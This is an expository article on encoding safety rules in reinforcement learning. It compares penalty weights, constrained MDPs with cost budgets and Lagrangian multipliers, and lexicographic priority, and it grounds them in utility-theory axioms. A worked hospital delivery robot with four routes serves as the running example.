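# Lexicographic Priority and Cost Budgets for Safety Rules in Reinforcement Learning

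## Safety rules, costs and rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, tries actions one after another and observes what follows. It learns from a numerical signal called reward, shifting towards the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Many applications have a safety rule as well as a task. For example, a hospital robot should deliver supplies without bringing contamination into a ward.

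A designer who wants the rule to come first can write it down in two main ways. One is to treat violations as a cost and cap that cost with a fixed budget, which gives a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The other is to rank the rule above the task reward in a lexicographic order, so that reward only breaks ties, just as a dictionary compares the second letters of two words only when their first letters match. Both approaches use the same terms, most of which the hospital robot can illustrate.

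### States, actions and returns

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. For the robot, the state might be its position in the corridors and one action might be "turn left". On a wet floor the turn might succeed nine times in ten, and a completed delivery might earn a reward of 10. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

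A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic ("at the lift, always turn left") or randomized ("at the lift, turn left seven times in ten").

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 for a delivery three steps from now counts as 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The return of a run is the sum of its discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Because chance affects every run, designers compare policies by expected return, the average return over all the runs a policy may produce. If a delivery with a reward of 10 succeeds in eight runs out of ten and there are no other rewards, the expected return before discounting is 8.

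The action-value function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Suppose that turning left at the lift brings the delivery in two steps and turning right brings it in three. With γ = 0.9, Q(lift, left) is 8.1 and Q(lift, right) is 7.29, so left is better. For the best possible policy, these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

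Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An agent that has the right values only needs to pick the action with the highest value in each state. The Q-learning algorithm starts from guesses and after every step moves its guess for Q(s, a) a little way towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). In a finite MDP, the guesses converge to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its corrections shrink at a suitable rate.

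### From a rule to a cost

A cost is a signal, separate from the task reward, that records when the agent breaks the rule. The simplest version is 1 at a violation and 0 otherwise. The risk of a policy is its expected total cost. The total is undiscounted here because discounting would make later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 would have only about 0.37 times the weight of an immediate one.

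The expected number of violations can differ from the probability of at least one violation. If one robot breaks a rule ten times in one run out of a hundred, and another breaks it once in each of ten runs out of a hundred, both have an expected total cost of 0.1 per run, but the first violates the rule in 1% of runs and the second in 10%. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a paper on norm-following agents, scores each violation −1, so an agent that maximises the total score minimises the expected number of violations. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) argues that what matters for hard safety rules is whether a run ever becomes unsafe, and that predicting a long sum of future costs makes learning needlessly slow and noisy. The two measures are equal when a run can incur the cost at most once, and a designer can define the cost so that this holds.

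Many rules depend on history, which is a harder problem. Under the rule "do not enter the ward after touching waste", a robot at the ward door may enter only if it has not touched waste, and a policy that sees only the robot's position cannot tell whether it has. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) reports experiments in which a policy that saw only the current state could not fully comply with a history-dependent rule. Low and Kumar's method gives the policy a learned summary of the run so far.

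When the designer can write the rule down, a finite automaton does the job more transparently. An automaton is a small machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them as it reads a sequence of symbols. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, build the cost from three parts. A translation function turns each step of the environment into a symbol, such as "waste" or "ward". The automaton reads the symbol and moves. A cost assignment then attaches a number to the automaton's state, usually zero everywhere except at a violation. For the ward rule, three automaton states are enough:

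| Automaton state | Robot touches waste | Robot enters ward | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Contaminated | Clean | Clean |
| Contaminated | Contaminated | Broken, cost 1 | Contaminated |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

A run that goes corridor, bin, corridor, ward takes the automaton from clean to contaminated and then, at the last step, to broken, with a cost of 1. A run that goes ward, bin, corridor has a cost of 0 because the contact came after the ward visit. The automaton stays in the broken state once it gets there and adds no further cost, so a run's total cost is at most 1 and the risk is exactly the probability of breaking the rule. If the hospital lets the robot disinfect itself, the designer adds a "disinfect" symbol that leads from contaminated back to clean.

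The last step is to add the automaton's state to the agent's state. The robot then learns what to do "at the ward door, contaminated" rather than just "at the ward door". If the building has 200 positions, the enlarged MDP has 600 states, and its cost depends only on the current state and action. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) uses the same construction for rewards. In one of its examples, an office robot earns a reward for bringing coffee to an office only if it has already picked up the coffee and has broken no decorations on the way. That reward depends on history if the state includes only the robot's position, but not if it also includes the machine's state.

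Quint and colleagues also tested whether the additional state helps a learning agent in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. With the automaton's state, the agent committed fewer violations than without it in nine of twelve tasks, and its task return was higher in seven and lower in five. The rule was not to touch a hazard, and following it requires no memory, so the experiment mostly shows that the automaton's state works as a warning of how close the agent is to a violation.

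A finite automaton can count to a fixed number but cannot keep an unbounded tally, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, so the method cannot express a rule that compares two running totals of any size. Rules about endless behaviour, such as "visit the charger again and again" (an omega-regular objective), need automata that read infinite runs.

### What strict precedence demands

Once the rule has a cost, the designer still has to decide how much a violation matters relative to the task. Under strict precedence, no gain in task reward justifies an avoidable increase in risk. The requirement is limited to avoidable risk because in many environments no policy is perfectly safe. The most a designer can ask for is the minimum attainable risk, R\*, which is the lowest risk any policy can reach in the given environment.

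Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state this priority as an axiom called Safety First. The axiom concerns two gambles, p and q, whose outcomes are all safe. If a critically unsafe outcome is mixed into p with any probability above zero, the mixture must rank below q, however good p is and however poor q is. Together with standard assumptions about rational preference, this means that gambles are compared first by their probability of safety, and by anything else only if those probabilities are equal. In the paper's example, an agent on a small grid has four steps, and leaving certain coloured squares carries a 0.1 chance of an unsafe event. From the green square, the best policy gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From the red square, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right for the reward.

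Strict precedence for a safety rule is harsher than it first sounds. Suppose a robot can take one of three corridors. The first is perfectly safe and earns nothing, the second is perfectly safe and earns 10, and the third earns nothing and breaks the rule one time in ten. Consider a policy that takes the second corridor except for one run in a million, when it takes the third. Strict precedence ranks this policy below one that always takes the first. Few people would agree with that ranking if breaking the rule only meant scuffing a wall. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves note that such objectives suit only settings where the goals cannot trade off against each other, and that these settings may be less common in practice.

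### Why a penalty does not state the requirement

The most familiar way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the agent maximises r − λc, where c is the cost and λ the size of the penalty. But the agent can then trade safety for reward at a rate set by λ. With λ = 100, a policy that raises risk by 0.01 scores higher if it earns more than one extra point of expected reward.

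An agent can also exchange safety for reward when nobody has written a penalty. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, describe a robot that patrols four corner rooms and earns reward for each completed round. A loose electrical wire blocks the short way between two of the rooms. The robot can retrace its steps to avoid the wire, or try to fix it and face a 1/5 chance of damage that disables it. If it fails, it loses all later reward but receives no other punishment. A robot that maximises expected discounted reward tries to fix the wire, because the gain from the shorter route outweighs the expected loss.

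In published driving research, such exchange rates can be far from what people would accept. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions from papers that trained simulated cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions for which they could make this comparison gave the crash a higher score.

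Their second test finds the crash rate at which a reward function gives driving and staying parked the same expected score. If parking scores 0, a successful trip 10 and a crash −990, driving breaks even when one trip in a hundred ends in a crash. With −9,990 for a crash, it breaks even at one in a thousand. Every finite penalty has a break-even rate, but strict precedence has none, because any avoidable chance of a crash makes driving worse than parking. For all nine reward functions, the break-even crash rate was at least as high as the estimated rate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

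A large enough penalty can give safety priority over reward in a finite MDP, which has finitely many deterministic policies that look only at the current state. Let δ be the smallest non-zero difference in risk between two of these policies, and Δ the largest difference in expected reward. With any penalty above Δ/δ, the safer of two such policies scores higher, and reward decides only between equally safe ones. If δ is 0.002 and Δ is 50, a penalty above 25,000 is enough. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) cites similar work by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, which sets the reward for unsafe states from the environment's controllability (roughly, how far actions can steer events) and its diameter (roughly, how long it takes to cross from one state to another). The aim is for an optimal policy to minimise the chance of reaching those states.

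So a penalty can produce the right behaviour, but only if the designer already knows a good deal about the environment. The right penalty size also depends on the task reward. If the hospital raises the reward per delivery tenfold, Δ grows tenfold, and the old penalty may no longer protect the ward. Very large penalties also cause problems in training. *CSPO* (2026) notes that large coefficients on penalties for exceeding a cost limit can make the learning signal noisier and the agent overly cautious.

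Trained agents also seldom reach the optimum, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no single reward based on the current state and action can reproduce a lexicographic ordering of all policies, apart from degenerate cases such as two objectives that already rank every policy the same way. They grant that some reward can make any one deterministic policy of the current state optimal, but it cannot also order the rest correctly. The robot with three corridors shows why. Any penalty below about 100 million ranks the one-in-a-million policy above the useless safe corridor, which violates strict precedence. A larger penalty corrects that ranking but fails for a sufficiently rarer exception.

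Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on fixed penalties in deep learning, also warn that such penalties can weaken accountability. A penalty coefficient sets a trade-off without setting a level that the model must meet. A language model that should produce no unsafe responses may end up producing a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, and a developer who lowers the coefficient can present the change as routine tuning. They propose using an explicit constraint instead, which sets a required level that anyone can check.

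### A delivery robot with four routes

The following example compares the formulations on the same illustrative figures. The robot carries supplies to a ward under the rule about waste, and it can take one of four routes. Every route ends in a corner with waste bins beside the ward door, and a robot that brushes a bin while turning in cannot stop before it crosses the threshold. The routes differ in how crowded this corner is and in how much the robot can deliver.

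| Route | Chance of breaking the rule, per run | Expected reward, per run |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.010 | 40 |
| X | 0.010 | 55 |
| Y | 0.011 | 90 |
| Z | 0.050 | 100 |

Each run is one delivery, and the automaton assigns the cost at most once per run, so the middle column gives the risk of each route. The reward column covers only the task and deducts nothing for violations. The robot may also choose its route at random. If it tosses a fair coin between X and Z before each run, its risk is 0.030 and its expected reward is 77.5, which are the averages of the two routes' values.

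Every route carries some risk, so no policy can satisfy an instruction never to break the rule, and R\* is above zero. The closest choice is between X and Y. Y breaks the rule one more time per thousand runs than X, but earns 35 more points per run.

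## Writing a safety rule as a cost budget

The hospital can settle the choice between the four routes by naming a number. It fixes a budget d, and the agent earns as much expected reward as it can while its risk stays at or below d. With J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) for its risk, the problem is:

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Formally, this is a CMDP. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which its publisher, Routledge, describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low while maximising throughput.

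Papers on learning agents usually discount the cost as well as the reward. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a suite of simulated robot tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning, defines its constraint on the discounted cost but scores trained agents on the undiscounted total per run. A designer who trains on a discounted cost should also check the undiscounted total.

### Solving for frequencies

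If the designer knows the transition probabilities, they can solve the problem exactly with a linear programme. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums, and standard software solves large ones quickly. Here the unknowns are the values q(s, a), the expected number of times per run that the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted if the problem has a discount. Expected return is the sum of q(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, and risk is the sum of q(s, a) × c(s, a).

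Some policy must be able to produce these frequencies. The robot can act in a state only as often as it arrives there, which gives one equation per state:

sum over a of q(s, a) = μ(s) + γ · sum over s′, a′ of P(s | s′, a′) · q(s′, a′)

μ(s) is the chance that a run starts in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the chance that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes that a set of non-negative numbers satisfies these equations if and only if it gives the frequencies of a real policy. For the ward robot's enlarged MDP of 600 states, with four actions in each, the programme has 2,400 unknowns, 600 equations and one inequality for the budget. Dividing the frequency of each action in a state by the total frequency of that state turns the solution back into a policy. If the robot is at the lift twice per run on average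 and turns left there 1.5 times, it should turn left with probability 0.75.

The equations use the same γ for reward and cost. If there are many constraints and each has its own discount factor, even checking whether any policy satisfies them all is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. Szepesvári (2020) cites this result by Eugene Feinberg in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

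### Putting a price on risk

A learning agent usually does not know the transition probabilities, and its states may be too numerous to list. The common alternative is the Lagrangian, which charges the agent a price λ for each unit of risk above the budget and credits it for each unit below:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

At a fixed λ this is just a penalty, with all the problems of penalties. The difference is that training also adjusts the price. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual rule:

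λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. The multiplier rises when the agent exceeds the budget and falls when it stays below the budget, though never below zero. The agent typically learns two value estimates, one for reward and one for cost, and λ sets how they combine.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies λ with the shadow price in resource allocation, the value of one more unit of a scarce resource. The survey names PPO-Lagrangian as the dominant method in practice. This method adds the adjustable λ to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.

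Adjusting λ matters most when the designer has no good guess for it. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares fixed and adaptive values of λ for agents that learn from recorded data. In a simulated drone task, three of the five fixed values led to costs between 2.5 and 18 times the limit, and the other two led to zero cost. The adaptive method's cost was 0.23 times the limit.

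For any Lagrange multiplier, the highest value of L is at least the reward of the best policy within the budget, because every policy within the budget has an L at least as high as its own reward. Each multiplier therefore gives an upper bound on the true optimum, and the search looks for the lowest one, which could still be above the optimum. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the two are equal if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy has risk strictly below d.

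Paternain and colleagues' proof uses the fact that policies can be averaged. If one policy is best for a tight budget and another for a loose budget, then for any weighted average of their risks and rewards, some policy achieves exactly that average. The best reward for any budget in between is therefore never below the straight line connecting the two. A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly, so they also bound the error this causes. If the network can match any policy to within ε in each state, the resulting frequencies of states and actions are off by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 can grow to 0.1.

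In a finite MDP, the linear programme guarantees the same equality for any budget that some policy can meet. Slater's condition is still useful because it bounds λ. If a policy stays below the budget by a margin m, the optimal λ is at most the reward this policy gives up, divided by m. As the budget approaches R\*, the margin shrinks and λ can become very large. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), on choosing among ready-made controllers, has an example in which cutting the budget from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the optimal λ from 0.11 to 6.04.

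### The four routes under a budget

For the delivery robot, let w, x, y and z be the shares of runs on each route. They are non-negative and add up to 1, and the linear programme is:

maximise 40w + 55x + 90y + 100z, subject to 0.010w + 0.010x + 0.011y + 0.050z ≤ d

With d = 0.02, the robot can always take Y and leave 0.009 of the budget unused. Taking Z instead adds 0.039 of risk per run, so the robot can take Z in 0.009/0.039 of runs, or about 23%. Its expected reward is then about 92.3. Switching from Y to Z gains 10 points for 0.039 of risk, which is 10/0.039, or about 256 points per unit of risk. Allowing one extra violation per thousand runs therefore raises the expected reward by about a quarter of a point per run.

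| Budget d | Best policy | Risk | Expected reward | Price λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | None qualifies | – | – | – |
| 0.0105 | X half the time, Y half the time | 0.0105 | 72.5 | 35,000 |
| 0.02 | Y about 77%, Z about 23% | 0.02 | 92.3 | 256 |
| 0.06 | Always Z | 0.050 | 100 | 0 |

With a budget of 0.005, the programme has no solution, because every route carries a risk of at least 0.010 and mixing routes only averages their risks. The update rule for λ would then raise λ indefinitely, since the risk exceeds the budget at every step. Once λ passed 35,000, the robot would settle on X.

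Suppose the price rule runs with d = 0.02, η = 1,000 and a starting λ of 250. Z scores 100 − 250 × 0.050 = 87.5 and Y scores 87.25, so the agent picks Z. Z exceeds the budget by 0.030, which raises λ to 280. Now Y scores higher, and λ falls by 9 in each round until it drops below about 256.4 and Z wins again. Over a cycle of 13 rounds, the agent picks Z three times and Y ten times, which matches the 23% and 77% of the exact solution.

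The average over training is therefore right, but the policy from any single round is not. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary round gets a robot that always takes Y or one that always takes Z, which uses two and a half times the budget. Knowing the ideal penalty weight does not help either because, as Szepesvári points out, every mixture of the tied policies has the same score at that weight, including mixtures that break the constraint.

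Real training shows similar swings. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the usual rule responds only to the accumulated excess, so it reacts late and overshoots. They added terms for the current excess and its rate of change, as an industrial controller does. In CRAX, agents with this correction exceeded the budget less during training than PPO-Lagrangian agents on every task where either exceeded it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both rules as special cases of a more general controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances.

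### What the agent does with its allowance

The agent is not penalized for risk below d. At d = 0.02 the robot could take Y on every run and break the rule 11 times in a thousand, but it uses the rest of the allowance and breaks the rule 20 times in a thousand to gain 2.3 more points per run. This is the correct solution to the problem as the hospital wrote it, not a training failure. Shakerinava and colleagues give a path-planning example with the same result, in which a non-zero risk limit yields a shorter route through the unsafe region.

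Trained agents often use most of their cost budget. On two CRAX tasks, Point Goal and Ant Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian used most of its budget of 25, while a related method settled at costs of 5.4 and 0.4 and earned less reward. Benchmark scoring encourages this. Tomilin and colleagues give the win to the method with the highest reward among those with a cost below 25, so a cost of 24 counts the same as a cost of 1. They describe policies that stay far below the limit as underusing the safety budget.

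The best policy may also have to randomize. At d = 0.0105, a robot that must stick to one route can do no better than X, which earns 55 points, while randomizing earns 72.5. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one budget, the robot therefore needs to randomize between two actions in at most one state. Szepesvári notes that randomization is still unwelcome in many applications, because a company will struggle to explain why chance decided what happened to a customer. But forbidding it makes the problem harder, and even finding out whether a deterministic policy can meet the constraints is NP-hard.

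The right action in a state can also depend on where other runs start. Suppose that half of the robot's runs begin at a depot with a risk-free route to the ward, and the other half face the usual four routes. With d = 0.02 over all runs, the robot can now take a risk of 0.04 on the runs that face the choice, because the depot runs carry none. It takes Z on about 74% of those runs instead of 23%, although nothing about the corner by the bins has changed. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to CMDPs violating two axioms of rational preference, independence and continuity.

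Finally, the budget limits only the average cost, so a single run can cost much more. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs for a simulated car during training. Agents trained with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an established method for budgets, had a mean cost of 16.75 per run, but the worst tenth of runs cost at least 53 and the worst hundredth at least 73. *Saute RL* proposes adding the unspent budget to the agent's state, so that the agent can tell when little is left. This reduced the mean cost to 0.22 and the 99th percentile to zero, with a task score of 2.81 compared with 2.91 for CPO. In CRAX, however, a version of the same method stayed within the budget on only a quarter of the tasks.

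*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, converting the remaining budget and time into a limit on the cost of each action. Both ideas suit costs that build up in small amounts. Under the ward rule, however, each run costs either 0 or 1, so the hospital can only enforce the 0.02 limit as an average over many runs.

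### Choosing the number

In benchmarks, the size of the budget is mostly a convention. Safety Gymnasium, a widely used suite of simulated robots, has a standard limit of 25, which recent work such as *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses. CRAX applies 25 to all eight of its tasks, although one adds cost when a walker exceeds a speed limit and another when a raised leg touches the floor. On two tasks at the easiest level, even agents that ignored cost ended within 25, so the budget made no difference there.

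To see how much the choice of budget matters, designers train agents at several values. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian agents with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and found that lowering the budget from 25 to 15 lost much more reward than raising it to 35 gained. The four routes show the same pattern, where the first small increase in risk above R\* adds 35 points and much larger increases after that add only 10.

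*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, sets a separate limit for each task. For a four-handed task with a cost on excessive motor power, Xu, Yang and colleagues tried limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. CPO agents played worse under the two tightest limits, while a second method showed no consistent pattern and played worst under the loosest. At 4.32, both methods were above the limit after five million steps. The limit may be out of reach, or the agents may have needed longer training.

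A designer with a single cost can check whether a budget d is achievable before adopting it. As Szepesvári explains, it is enough to ignore the reward, minimise the cost alone and compare the minimum, R\*, with d. In a known finite MDP, R\* can be computed exactly. A learning agent gives only an estimate, which is too high if training falls short of the minimum-cost policy.

Some recent methods don't fix the budget in advance. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a range of budgets, up to 15 or 50 depending on the task, and adjusts the penalty weight on cost after deployment. It caps this weight at the largest tested value at which agents keep more than 75% of the return they earn with no penalty. The average weight in its tests peaked below half the cap, but if a strict budget required a weight above the cap, the method would protect the reward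 and let the cost exceed the budget.

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) addresses cases where the safety threshold is unknown, as when a driverless car enters an unfamiliar area, and estimates it from experience. In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro search for the policy and the constraint level together, and add a relaxation cost for loosening the constraint.

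Relaxation can make an impossible budget feasible, but the penalty for relaxing it brings back the exchange rate that the budget was meant to remove. Suppose the hospital sets d = 0.005 and penalizes the robot by a million times the square of any excess. Relaxing the budget to 0.010 allows route X, with a penalty of 25 points and a net reward of 30. Relaxing it to 0.011 allows route Y, with a penalty of 36 and a net reward of 54. The robot chooses Y, although X is safer.

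### When a budget is the right choice

A budget suits a risk that someone with authority has already accepted. If an infection-control committee has agreed to at most 20 contaminations per thousand deliveries, d = 0.02 expresses that decision directly, and a robot that uses the whole allowance is doing what the committee permitted. The budget also gives the checkable level that Ramirez and colleagues ask for, since an inspector can count violations over a few thousand runs. Unlike a penalty, it keeps its effect if the hospital raises every reward tenfold. The best mixture of Y and Z at d = 0.02 stays the same, and only the shadow price changes, from 256 to about 2,560.

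The algorithms are also mature. *CSPO* compares its new method with eleven earlier ones, all of them in a shared software library. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian agents stayed within the budget on 96% of the tasks across three difficulty levels, compared with 12% for agents that ignored cost. However, PPO-Lagrangian had the highest reward of any safe method on only two of the 24 tasks. Agents still break the limit while they learn. On one CRAX task, nearly every method exceeded the budget during training and met it by the end, so a designer who trains on a real ward has to protect it by other means until training ends.

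## Ranking a safety rule above the task reward

If the hospital ranks the rule above the reward, it does not have to name a number. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the best policy under a ranking with nested sets of policies. Start with the set Π₀ of all policies. Π₁ contains the policies in Π₀ that do best on the highest-ranked objective, Π₂ contains the policies in Π₁ that do best on the next objective, and so on down the list. A policy is lexicographically optimal if it belongs to the last set. With one safety rule and one task reward, there are two steps:

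Π₁ = the policies whose risk equals R\*

Π₂ = the policies in Π₁ with the highest expected reward

For the delivery robot, taking Y or Z on any share of runs raises the risk above 0.010. Π₁ therefore contains W, X and every mixture of the two, and R\* is 0.010. W earns 40 and X earns 55, so the best policy in Π₁ always takes X. The robot gives up the 35 extra points on Y to avoid one violation in a thousand runs, and it would make the same choice if Y earned 35,000 extra points.

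Skalse and colleagues point out that a designer can rank objectives without knowing what level of safety the environment allows. If the hospital moved some bins and every risk in the table halved, the robot would still take X, now with a risk of 0.005. But the ranking is sensitive to tiny differences in risk. If W's risk in the original table were 0.0099, Π₁ would contain only W, and the robot would lose 15 points per run to avoid one violation in ten thousand runs.

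The list can also have more than two levels. One agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* first minimises norm violations, then minimises non-compliance with the norms it has itself defeated, and only then maximises reward.

### Why no single score reproduces the order

A penalty merges risk and reward into one score, but no finite penalty reproduces the lexicographic order over all policies. A more complicated formula would fail too, because no numerical function represents the lexicographic order of the points in a plane. Suppes (1955) mentions this result, by the economist Gérard Debreu, in *Decision Processes*, a review of a book of papers on choice.

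The four routes show why. Suppose some score ranked every policy correctly. The robot can reach any risk between 0.010 and 0.050 in two ways, by mixing W with Z or by mixing X with Z. At a risk of 0.02, for example, both mixtures take Z on a quarter of runs, and they earn 55 and 66.25. The mixture with X earns more at the same risk, so it must score higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores at every risk level. Gaps at different risk levels can't overlap, because every policy with a lower risk must outscore every policy with a higher one. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would be at least as many fractions as risk levels. That is impossible, because all fractions can be listed one after another but the points of an interval can't, so no such score exists.

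The argument relies on the robot being able to randomize. If it had to choose from a finite number of policies, the designer could number them from worst to best, and a large enough penalty could also put them in the right order.

### The axioms behind a single number

The usual justification for maximising a single expected number comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1940s they asked which preferences over lotteries such a number can represent, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. For the hospital, the outcomes of a run might be a full load, a half load or an empty trolley. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem rests on four axioms.

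Completeness means that for any two lotteries, such as a certain half load and a coin toss between a full load and an empty trolley, the hospital either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles of preference. If the hospital prefers a full load to the coin toss and the coin toss to an empty trolley, it must prefer a full load to an empty trolley.

Independence means that a preference between two options stays the same when both are mixed with the same third option. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. If someone prefers an apple to a banana, and two coins both give chocolate on tails, that person should prefer the coin that gives an apple on heads to the one that gives a banana on heads. This must hold however the coins are weighted, as long as both are weighted the same way.

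Continuity means that for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. If the hospital prefers a full load to a half load and a half load to an empty trolley, a certain half load might be as good as a 60% chance of a full load and a 40% chance of an empty trolley.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome has a number, its utility, such that the lottery with the higher expected utility is always better. These utilities come from the break-even points. If a full load has utility 1 and an empty trolley 0, a half load has utility 0.6. The zero and scale can be chosen freely, but the preferences determine everything else.

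The continuity axiom implies that everything can be traded off. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, trace it to the idea in economics that a person will always give up some of one good for enough of another. They also report the criticism that economists may have assumed it more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way.

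### Hausner's theorem

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom and kept completeness, transitivity and independence. Each lottery then has a list of expected utilities instead of one, and the lists are compared lexicographically. For a designer who accepts these three axioms but holds that no amount of task reward can make up for a loss of safety, a lexicographic order is the only option, not just a convenient one.

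Blume and colleagues show that with n possible outcomes, the list never needs more than n − 1 levels. A lottery over n outcomes has n − 1 degrees of freedom, since its probabilities must add up to 1, and each level of the ranking uses up at least one. With infinitely many outcomes, the list may need infinitely many levels unless a further axiom prevents it. This matters for reinforcement learning because allowing runs of any length creates infinitely many outcomes. Shakerinava and colleagues state their general theorem for runs with a finite number of levels, so it appears to need such a condition. Their main result does not, because they derive its two levels directly.

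The utilities in the list are less unique than a single utility, because the designer can add any multiple of a higher-ranked utility to a lower-ranked one without changing the order. Adding a violation penalty to the robot's task reward therefore doesn't change the order. Subtracting 1,000 points per violation lowers W's reward from 40 to 30 and X's from 55 to 45, but X still wins because the reward is only used to compare policies with equal risk. Adding a multiple of the reward to the safety level, however, would change the order.

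A single number can also represent a lexicographic ranking if it is allowed to be infinitely large. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009) studies outcomes so good that even the slightest chance of one is better than any lottery without it. A catastrophe is the reverse case, where even the slightest chance is worse than any lottery without it. Besides a lexicographic list, the paper obtains a single utility in the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large quantities. For a safety rule, this would amount to an infinite penalty. An ordinary computer would still have to store the infinite and finite parts separately, which is the same as storing the list.

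### The Safety First axiom

Economists had a model of strict safety long before reinforcement learning. Blume and colleagues describe a two-level utility by John Chipman for an investor who fears ruin. The first level is 0 for ruin and 1 for any other outcome, so its expected value is the probability of avoiding ruin. The second level is essentially wealth. The investor minimises the chance of ruin and uses expected wealth only to choose between gambles with the same chance of ruin.

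Shakerinava and colleagues arrive at a similar utility from their Safety First axiom. Write o† for the critically unsafe outcome, such as a contaminated ward. For all lotteries p and q over safe outcomes, and every ε above zero:

ε · o† + (1 − ε) · p is worse than q

This contradicts continuity, which requires some probability α at which a full load with probability α, and contamination otherwise, is as good as a certain half load. For any α below 1, even 0.999999, the mixture is worse than the half load. At α = 1 it is a full load, which is better, so no α makes the two equally good. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore assume continuity only among safe outcomes, where loads still trade off against each other in the usual way, and keep the other three axioms for all lotteries.

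Any lottery then splits into a probability α that the run stays safe and a lottery p over the outcomes if it does. In the paper's example, a lottery has a 1/3 chance of the unsafe outcome, a 1/2 chance of outcome x and a 1/6 chance of outcome y. Its α is 2/3, and its p gives x with probability 3/4 and y with probability 1/4. Of two lotteries, the one with the higher α is better, and p matters only if their α values are equal.

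Routes X and Y show how this follows from the axioms. Route X has a 0.010 chance of contamination and route Y has a 0.011 chance. Independence lets the hospital remove the 0.010 chance they share and compare a run on X that is certain to be safe with a run on Y that still has about a 0.001 chance of contamination. By Safety First, X is better.

The resulting utility has two parts. A safe outcome o gets (0, u(o)), where u is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). Averaging over a lottery with safety probability α gives:

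( α − 1, α × expected utility given safety )

The first entry is the negative of the risk. The factor α in the second entry doesn't affect the comparison, because the second entries are compared only when both lotteries have the same α.

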